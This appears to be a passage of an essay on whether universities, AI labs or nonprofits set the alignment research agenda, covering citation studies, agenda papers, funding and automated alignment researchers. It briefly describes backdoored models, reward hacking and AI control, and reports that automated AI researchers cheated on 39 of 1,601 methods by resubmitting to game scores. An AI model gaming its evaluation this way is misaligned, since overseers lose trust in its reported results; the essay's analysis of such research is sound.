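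The researchers illustrate this with six papers. Papers 1, 2 and 3 contain the phrase, so its frequency is 1/2. Papers 2, 4 and 5 cite a paper that contains it, but only paper 2 repeats it, so the sticking factor is 1/3. Papers 1, 3 and 6 cite no such paper, but 1 and 3 still contain the phrase, so the sparking factor is 2/3. The score is 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 0.25. The phrase is twice as common in papers that don't cite a paper containing it as in papers that do, so citations explain little of its spread here.

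The real dataset had 166,455 papers. The researchers kept phrases that scored above 0.25 and appeared at least 20 times, which left 251. The largest group was medical terms, with 70 phrases, and about a fifth were unrelated or meaningless, such as "paper" and "results". The study covers AI research in general, of which alignment is a tiny part.

To compare organisations, the researchers calculated the sticking factor separately for each kind of author. Suppose papers 1 and 3 in the example come from companies. Papers 2 and 5 each cite one of them, but only paper 2 repeats the phrase, so the phrase's sticking factor for companies is 1/2.

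Across all phrases, the researchers found no significant difference in stickiness between purely academic papers and purely Big Tech ones. But when they compared only phrases that appeared in both groups, those phrases were stickier in the Big Tech papers.

These results can both be true because universities write about many things that companies don't. In an invented example, one phrase has a sticking factor of 0.10 in university papers and 0.15 in Big Tech papers, a second has 0.20 and 0.25, and a third appears only in university papers, with 0.30. Each group averages 0.20, although Big Tech has the higher factor for both shared phrases.

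Comparing the same phrases is fairer, but it still doesn't show who influenced whom. Suppose a paper from 2019 uses a phrase and cites both a university paper from 2015 and a company paper from 2018 that contain it. The method counts this as a success for both, even if the company took the phrase from the university.

Almost 98% of the papers were purely academic, and only around 0.5%, or roughly 800 papers, were purely Big Tech. When the researchers compared all phrases, they left out sticking factors of zero, which favours a small group. If only three later papers cite Big Tech's use of a phrase, for example, the lowest possible value above zero is 1/3. The same problem may have exaggerated Big Tech's lead on shared phrases.

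For alignment, the study's larger limitation is its coverage. Its data end in 2020, and its list of 17 Big Tech companies, chosen by market value, includes Siemens and Samsung but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Giziński and colleagues explain that the usual databases omit much of what organisations like the latter two publish. They also count nonprofits and government institutes as academic, so papers from a group like Truthful AI would be counted with those from universities.

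The study is more useful on joint work. About 46% of papers with both Big Tech and academic authors were cited at least once by others in the dataset, compared with 39% of purely Big Tech papers and 35% of purely academic ones. Any study that classifies every paper as either industry or academic therefore misclassifies some of the most influential work.

### Which safety papers attract citations

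In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included the labs missing from that list. They collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They sorted the papers using keywords and then a language model, and identified 795 academic and 383 corporate papers on safety and reliability.

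As in the AI100 study, they divided the credit for each paper and its citations equally among its authors, but they gave each author only one affiliation. The earlier example, a paper by a student, a professor with a part-time lab job and two lab employees, would therefore count as half or three-quarters corporate, depending on which affiliation they gave the professor. Recording only one affiliation per author hides some collaboration, which may be one reason they found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups.

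Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Their lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing models, while papers on ethics and bias made up a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'. The companies' lead largely disappears when one counts papers instead of citations, although Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any of the universities.

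The study also reports an average of 22 citations for an academic paper and 78 for a corporate one. These averages cover all generative AI research, not safety research specifically. The corporate advantage belongs to a few labs more than to companies in general. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper and Anthropic 131, but Microsoft averaged 32, close to the University of Washington's 30. Corporate papers were still several times as likely to be among the most-cited 1% after the researchers accounted for topic, so subject alone doesn't explain the advantage.

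Averages like these are a weak basis for comparing institutions because a single paper can change them substantially. The dataset records no citations for the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000. OpenAI's total in the study was 17,709 citations for the equivalent of 64 papers. Including InstructGPT would raise that total by 73% and the average to more than 470, which would widen the labs' lead.

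Other gaps in the data understate universities' contribution. The data start in 2020 and cover generative AI, so they exclude the preference-learning papers of 2011 and the Texas work on TAMER. RLHF therefore first appears in the dataset when companies were already leading the work on it. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their counts do not measure originality, and that in many areas universities establish the basic concepts that companies then apply and refine.

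The study includes no nonprofits, and its affiliation rule can credit their work to a university. For example, the nonprofit Truthful AI led the original paper on emergent misalignment, which had eight authors. One of them, Owain Evans, worked at Truthful AI and was also affiliated with Berkeley. If the database lists both affiliations, Berkeley gets credit for an eighth of the paper and its citations. The other seven-eighths aren't counted, because none of the other authors' institutions is on the study's list.

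### Papers that companies pay for

Companies can also influence research by funding it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, focusing on 2018 to 2022. It uses the acknowledgements to sort them into papers with industry funding, papers with only public or nonprofit funding, and papers that named no funder. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

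Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. To see whether other AI researchers favour a group, the study also calculated

citation preference ratio = citations received ÷ citations expected from the group's share of papers

The ratio of a group's share of citations to its share of papers would be 1.2 if the group had 12% of the citations and 10% of the papers. For industry-funded papers, this ratio had passed 1 by 2021.

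The medians are more convincing than the claim that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% of papers in the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h recent papers have at least h citations each. It normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this division makes larger groups look worse. The industry-funded group had 4,801 papers, while the others had about 25,000 and 20,000.

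The study's title also claims that industry-funded research is more insular, meaning that it prefers to cite other industry-funded papers. Industry-funded papers did cite each other about 2% more than average, but the other two groups favoured their own papers even more. The recency bias in the title is real but small. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the work cited by papers without funding (5.03 years).

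Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. Squaring the correlation, the usual way to calculate this share, gives only 1.8%. Funding may still affect citations, but something else explains most of the variation.

A study of acknowledgements measures corporate funding rather than corporate research. A Stanford paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded, while a paper by Google employees who thank no outside funder may well count as unfunded. The study could in principle detect the influence of grants like OpenAI's for weak-to-strong generalization, but its data end before OpenAI offered those grants. The data also leave out NeurIPS because the database did not cover it.

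### How the mix of safety topics changed

A topic count can show when an idea became popular, regardless of who started it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) mainly studied whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, but also counted safety topics. Language models classified the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 of the papers as safety research.

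Safety papers on interpretability and understanding models rose from 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, and from about 0.3% to 2.1% of all papers the conferences accepted. Their share of safety papers fell from 56% to 33% because the total number of safety papers grew faster, from 34 to 1,282.

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because other topics grew faster. The number of papers on it went from about six to about eight. Work on attacking, training and restricting models rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers. This includes red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The 2020 shares are unstable because they are based on only 34 papers. If three of those had belonged to another topic, a share would have changed by nearly nine percentage points.

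The results also depend on what counts as safety. Silva compared the classification with an earlier one by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition that included robustness. Of 1,882 papers they had called safety research, Silva's first screening put only 27% in that category. The two classifications agreed much more closely on which papers were about ethics.

The study covers only the main programmes of the conferences, so it excludes preprints and reports on company websites, such as the interactive web pages where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. It counted only 14 conference papers on scheming and deception in six years, and two on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Independent organisations and labs do a good deal of work on these subjects outside conferences, so the true numbers are certainly higher.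 The study also did not record where authors worked, so it doesn't show whether universities or labs were behind any of the changes.

### Which stages the counts can detect

Searching for a phrase can help find the first statement of an idea if the idea arrived with a new name and kept it. A search for "direct preference optimization" should lead to Stanford's abstract of May 2023, and a search for "emergent misalignment" should lead to the paper from Truthful AI. Searches are less reliable for RLHF and sparse autoencoders because earlier researchers used other names for much the same ideas. Giziński and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats synonyms as separate ideas.

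Citation totals don't show whether a paper first demonstrated a method or scaled it up. They probably favour scaling, since more people want to read about a method once it works on a model they have heard of. InstructGPT had 13,000 citations partly because it described the method behind a famous product, and few of the people citing it needed to know about TAMER.

Adoption barely shows up in this kind of data, because when labs acknowledge using a method, they often do so in a model's documentation instead of a research paper. Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, which are documents of this kind. That was reasonable for a study of research papers, but it removed some of the best evidence that a lab had used an idea.

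Citation totals can be misleading about how well a method did in outside tests. Kantamneni and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did not improve their classifiers, but their paper still added to the citation total for Anthropic's work. A method that many people tried and rejected could have more citations than one they used without citing it.

Funding statements record support that may come before any of the five stages. Topic counts mostly detect an idea after many groups have taken it up, and conference papers add months of delay. So the counts are best at measuring how much attention an idea received once it was public. They are much worse at showing where it came from or whether anyone outside research used it.

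### A study that could measure direction

To measure direction, researchers would have to follow ideas instead of papers, and choose the ideas before finding out which ones succeeded. One way to do it would be:

1. Draw a random sample of alignment papers from each year, covering universities, labs and independent organisations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, offer a good starting point. To compare AI safety with AI ethics, they collected 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, including preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers. For affiliations that the databases lack, researchers could read the papers' own title pages, as *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does for conference papers.
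2. Write down the method or finding in each paper without relying on its name. Then have readers who can't see the authors' affiliations find the earliest version and date each of the five stages.
3. Read the sentences that cite the idea and record whether the later authors used it, tested it or only mentioned it.
4. Search system cards and technical reports for adoption, and ask lab employees in confidence which methods they use and when they started. This is the only step that could find an idea a lab had before a university published it.
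5. Record job moves and shared authors, so that an idea that travelled with a person doesn't look like an independent discovery.
6. Compare rates in both directions. Of the ideas that universities stated first, what share did labs replicate or extend within three years, and what share of the labs' ideas did universities replicate or extend?

The comparison has to use the same step, such as publishing a paper, in both directions. A university can publish a paper about a lab's method much more easily than a lab can put a university's method into a product. Comparing those two rates would therefore make labs look more influential even if both sides gave each other's work equal attention.

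Such a study would also need a large sample. Suppose labs take up 5% of university ideas and universities take up 10% of lab ideas. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 ideas from each side. The five companies in the citation study published only 383 safety papers in just over five years, and not all were about alignment. Researchers would have to include more labs and more years, or settle for detecting only larger differences. If the true rates were 5% and 50%, a few dozen ideas from each side would be enough.

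## Who has set the alignment research agenda, and when?

The researchers who choose a problem are often not the ones who solve it. Universities had much of the solution to one alignment problem, how to train systems whose goals nobody can write down, before AI labs chose to work on it. Knox and Stone in Texas wanted to let people train robots and game-playing programs by hand. Their approach became an answer to the alignment problem only when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind went looking for a way to train such systems.

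Agenda documents, in which researchers list the problems they want others to work on, are more useful than citation counts, which can't separate these two contributions. But anyone can write a list, so a list is better evidence of influence when funding, experiments or job moves followed it.

### The first list and the first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists the priorities that came out of the conference. Stuart Russell was at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had previously worked at Google, and Max Tegmark was at MIT and was president of the Future of Life Institute. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting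 the list.

The short-term priorities covered economics, law, ethics and reliable software. One question was how a system can meet its specification and still do something nobody wants. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

The long-term priorities concerned systems that might surpass people at most mental work. For these, Russell and colleagues cited many reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The problems included how to give a machine human values, how to build one that lets people switch it off, and how to trust one that rewrites itself. The last is partly a problem in logic, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency. A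 machine that reasons within such a system therefore can't straightforwardly prove that a successor reasoning in the same way is reliable.

Funding followed within months. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, including about $6 million for a first round of grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced 37 winning teams, which received about $7 million in total, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy described these as the first grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academics.

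Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led three of the projects on learning human values. Christiano was later the first author of the 2017 paper that scaled up learning from human preferences, and Evans founded Truthful AI, which discovered emergent misalignment. The grants may have mattered more for drawing such people into the field, or keeping them there, than for the projects themselves.

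Deep learning was under-represented among the winners, although it was already the most active part of AI. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might be one reason. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

### A list for machine learning researchers

Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had helped to review the 2015 applications. In June 2016 he published a list of his own with five colleagues. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

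- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route.
- Reward hacking: paid for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what to throw away, although people can't answer a question about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping techniques without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean factories and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

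All five are easy to state but hard to fix. For example, one might prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any change to the room, but then it would also try to stop other people from changing anything. Penalising it only for differences from how the room would look if it had stood still avoids that problem, but standing still isn't always safe, such as when the robot is halfway through lifting a heavy box.

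Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. They credited MIRI with earlier work on some of the same issues, but described that work as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". This was a little unfair to MIRI, which also turned to machine learning that year. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* sets out a research agenda for making advanced systems built with current techniques act as intended.

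The new list appealed to funders. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation.

The relationships between lab employees and charitable funders began before the employees took their lab jobs, so they don't necessarily mean that lab employees were already steering charitable money. According to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei met MIRI in 2013, before Amodei worked at Google.

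*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, then made several of the problems testable as small puzzles on a grid. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but failed where the reward left out something the designers cared about. Amodei and Christiano themselves worked on scalable oversight, through learning from human preferences in 2017 and debate in 2018.

### DeepMind's plan, and what it left out

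The next influential agenda relied almost entirely on one method. To build agents that behave as their user intends, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. Five of the six authors were at DeepMind, and David Krueger was an intern there from Mila, an academic institute in Montreal.

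The plan assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Some results are too complicated for anyone to judge alone, so Leike and colleagues proposed applying the method repeatedly. In an invented example, a user who can't check a 300-page safety manual trains an agent to find contradictions between pages, which the user can check. With that agent's help, the user judges manuals and trains a second agent to write them.

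The DeepMind team chose the problem but took much of the solution from universities. For its feedback methods, it cited the Texas work on TAMER and the European papers on preferences. The team explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

Two academics, Andrew Critch at Berkeley and David Krueger, took up that question in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which gives much of its attention to AI systems that serve several people at once. *ARCHES* describes its research directions as ways to pursue the broader priorities of 2015, and notes that one of MIRI's agendas did not directly address systems with several stakeholders.

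The following year, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named alignment as only one of four areas, alongside robustness to unusual events and attacks, monitoring, and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Dan Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and Schulman at OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The paper warned that competition could push companies into taking shortcuts on safety, which is notable because Carlini and Schulman worked for competing companies.

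Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, a nonprofit that later offered researchers free computing time. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. The programme's subject overlapped with the 2021 list, though that doesn't show that the list led to the programme.

### OpenAI turns an agenda into a programme

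In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme led by Jan Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The first goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. This was close to Leike's 2018 plan, except that AI would now help do the research as well as judge results.

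That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships. The suggested topics included weak-to-strong generalization, on which OpenAI published its first results the same day. The total was similar to that of the 2015 grants, but this time a company chose the topics.

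In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and within a week OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised fifth. University researchers continued to publish on weak-to-strong generalization after the team was dissolved.

### More lists, and more people writing them

Usman Anwar and more than 30 colleagues, most of them at universities, published *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* in April 2024. Krueger, by then at Cambridge, was the senior author. The paper lists 18 challenges in the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for training and deploying them, and their effects on society, and divides these into more than 200 questions. The list is a good overview of the field, but it is hard to use for judging the paper's influence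 because almost any later safety project would match one of the questions.

Three more lists appeared in the first half of 2025. In January, Anthropic recommended directions to outside researchers, including better evaluations, oversight of systems that outperform their supervisors, and AI control. Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit, had established control as a research topic in 2023, so part of Anthropic's list came from outside the company.

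Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* followed in April. It set aside accidents and wider social risks to focus on misuse and misalignment. It proposed two defences against misalignment, which were to train the model well and then to monitor and restrict it in case the training failed. The paper mainly described the lab's own strategy.

In May, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries published the Singapore Consensus. They came from universities, governments and the main labs, and the organisers included Russell and Tegmark. They sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A list acceptable to so many institutions, including American and Chinese ones, was almost bound to be broad, so it is better evidence of which subjects had become respectable than of who had proposed them.

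### Who pays in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. ARIA, a British government research agency, had committed £59 million to one programme on safeguarded AI.

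The Alignment Project did more than copy the labs' priorities. In its research agenda, it says it deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives two goals: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from a fund that had grown to £27 million. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Two of the recipients, economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, are studying incentives and what an AI system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose outcome is easier to predict. LawZero,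 a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. OpenAI joined after the institute had published its agenda, so its money can't have shaped the original version. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI says the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. Five of the seven advisers are academics, though one of them, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board. The other two come from Redwood Research and Google DeepMind.

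The February announcement promised a second round in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Governments, like companies, can change their funding plans after academics have designed projects around them.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, also comes with a call for proposals. Experts from universities, industry and nonprofits informed its questions, and applicants may propose others that serve the same scientific aims. The funder compares frontier AI development to alchemy and wants a proper science of what makes a system trustworthy.

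Anthropic has a more direct way to influence what outsiders study, a fellowship programme that more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from it. Fellows spend four months on questions that Anthropic staff pitch to them and that fit the company's research priorities. The Alignment Project, by contrast, asks mathematicians and economists what their fields can offer. The fellowships have probably affected published research more so far, if only because they started earlier and the projects are short.

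### Three periods

The authors' employers show no steady trend across these documents. Labs employed none of the three authors in 2015, four of six in 2016, five of six in 2018 and two of four in 2021. There were clearer changes in who could act on a list, and these suggest two reasonable dividing lines, in mid-2016 and early 2023.

Before mid-2016, alignment research was mostly theory, which needs no model and little money. Companies published their main advances in detail, and academics could rebuild many of the systems and work on nearly any problem on the 2015 list. However, few of those problems involved the technology that would soon dominate AI.

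From mid-2016 to 2022, a small circle of people, many of them at labs, set the experimental agenda. At first almost anyone could contribute, because the gridworld puzzles needed hardly any computing and training a system to play an Atari game from human feedback was also inexpensive. As language models grew, labs kept their best models to themselves but still described their methods. OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, citing misuse, and never released the weights of GPT-3, but it did publish its recipe for InstructGPT. Berkeley researchers could still write an agenda in 2021, but few universities could examine the internals of the most important models.

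Since early 2023, outside researchers have had more access to capable models but less information about how the leading ones are trained. Meta's LLaMA and its successors gave academics capable models they could inspect and retrain. OpenAI, which had sold fine-tuning of GPT-3 since 2021, extended the service to its chat models, starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. But OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

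This probably helps explain why outside researchers so often examine and attack finished models and so rarely study how labs train them. Public alarm about chatbots could also explain it, and the two causes arose within months of each other, so we can't separate their effects by dates alone.

### The case that labs lead

On one reading, labs decide what the field works on because they have the models, the money and the benchmarks. The best evidence for this is weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI posed the question and offered grants, and a theoretical literature began within six months. Sparse autoencoders also support this reading, since many academics took them up after Anthropic's work and then studied the ones Google DeepMind released for free.

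The best argument against the claim that labs set the agenda is that they hired people who already had one. Amodei and Christiano were working on these problems before they joined OpenAI, and Leike took versions of one plan to three companies. On this view, the labs gave researchers the means to pursue a problem they had already chosen. The argument is incomplete, though, because a company also decides which of its employees' interests to pay for.

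The claim about money is harder to judge because labs don't disclose what they spend internally. Governments and philanthropists fund most of the open grant programmes described here. But if the Superalignment team had received a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, that would probably have been worth more than all those grants together.

The claim about benchmarks is the weakest. While working at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks co-wrote MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, as well as HarmBench for jailbreaks and MASK for honesty under pressure. Labs use all three kinds of test, and a lab that measures its progress on an outside researcher's benchmark lets that researcher set part of its agenda.

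### The case that universities supply the foundations

Universities supplied many alignment methods. DeepMind's 2018 alignment plan depended on academic work on preferences, and Stanford's DPO is now a common tool.

Academics can supply a method without setting the agenda. The Paris group wanted to train robot swarms. The Stanford group wanted a simpler version of a recipe that OpenAI had made important, so in that case the lab's problem came first. Labs have been slower to follow when academics chose the problem themselves, as with assistance games or systems that serve many people.

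Backdoors are a good counterexample, because universities identified the problem and made it a recognised topic before a frontier lab turned it into a question about alignment. A backdoored model behaves well until its input contains a secret trigger. Researchers at New York University demonstrated this in image classifiers in 2017. Hendrycks and colleagues later included backdoors in their list, giving the example of a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. In 2024 Anthropic led *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models.

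### The case that independent organisations come first

The third reading is that nonprofits notice problems early and everyone else follows. The long-term half of the 2015 list supports this reading because it cites MIRI many times. So does the 2018 plan, which names MIRI's agendas among those it builds on. Two people who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems* also knew MIRI's thinking at first hand from the 2013 meeting.

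Amodei and colleagues found a lot of earlier machine learning research on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. MIRI's claim to have come first is therefore plausible for reward hacking, which is close to its work on machines that tamper with their own reward, but weak for distributional shift. The general worry is also older than MIRI. Norbert Wiener wrote about it at MIT in 1960, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni at the University of Washington proposed a formal version of Asimov's first law of robotics in 1994.

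Being first also doesn't mean that others followed. MIRI's early work on logic had little visible effect on what labs did, and the problems spread once Amodei and his co-authors had restated them as experiments. The recent cases are stronger evidence that labs followed. OpenAI published a follow-up to Truthful AI's discovery within four months, and Anthropic recommended Redwood's topic to other researchers a little over a year after Redwood's first paper on it. In both cases, the nonprofit had run experiments on language models as well as describing a danger.

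### Automated alignment researchers

All three readings assume that people come up with the ideas. In 2026 Anthropic tested how far AI systems could take over that part. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, who is now at Anthropic, had agents propose and run experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a topic from OpenAI's agenda. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, presented the project as a way for alignment to keep up as AI helps build its successors. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human researchers, but the gains vanished in production.

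A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure:

1. Other agents surveyed the literature.
2. Five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum.
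3. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result.
4. A monitor checked the code for cheating, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
5. The method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 would score 50%. The team combined the benchmark scores for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when scores are uneven. Scores of 50% and 8% give 20%, where an ordinary average would give 29%, and a zero on any benchmark gives zero overall. The team excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

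The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with 28 people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

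This was a very uneven contest. The people submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could test an idea, see the result and fix it. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The scoring rule made both problems worse, because an idea that helped on four benchmarks and did nothing on a fifth scored zero, and the person who submitted it had no chance to find out. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

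Anthropic publicized the result less carefully. Its summary gives 85% for the automated researchers on deception and 20% for the human ones. The 20% appears to be an average over the human ideas, since a chart in the paper marks individual ones at 51% and 68%. The best AI method in the main experiment reached 82%, which still clearly beats those two human ideas, but by a much smaller margin than the summary gives.

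In a second, more informative test, the team started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same. However, both sets of agents had read the same published research, so the test shows only that one extra idea from an expert added little to the many human ideas they already had.

The study also included a trial closer to real development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents had optimised for the same kind of audit that measured the result, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so these figures don't show that the agents nearly matched Anthropic's whole alignment process.

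### What cheap ideas would change

People selected the ten failures and the benchmarks, and these agents searched for methods. Chen and colleagues propose this division of labour, with people also refining the methods afterwards. If it lasts, whoever defines a failure and builds a good test for it will have more influence than before, because a lab can then start hundreds of attempts to fix it at once. Universities and nonprofits have often been good at defining failures and building tests for them.

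Outsiders could run the search too. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the people received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding processors, which is less than one person's pay for eight hours. The code is public and the target models are small. But outsiders can't get an unfinished version of Claude to practise on, or a lab's best model before its release.

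Making ideas easier to generate would matter less if a lack of ideas had never limited research. Wen and colleagues write that they already had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, labs gain mainly from faster testing, and the outsiders who face the most competition are those who publish small improvements to known methods. For example, a doctoral student with a slightly better method for reducing flattery is now competing with a system that tried 221 such methods.

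The agenda also risks narrowing to problems that can be scored. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed the same published approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen's team cite, warn that automated research is dangerous where people can't reliably judge the results, because errors go unnoticed. Debate was meant for those cases, and no benchmark can settle whether it works. Even with good benchmarks, the agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

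The short papers are the most interesting part for tracing where ideas come from. Each had to cite at least five earlier works, so a lab that runs such agents builds a detailed record of whose research it uses. Outsiders can see that record only if the lab publishes it.
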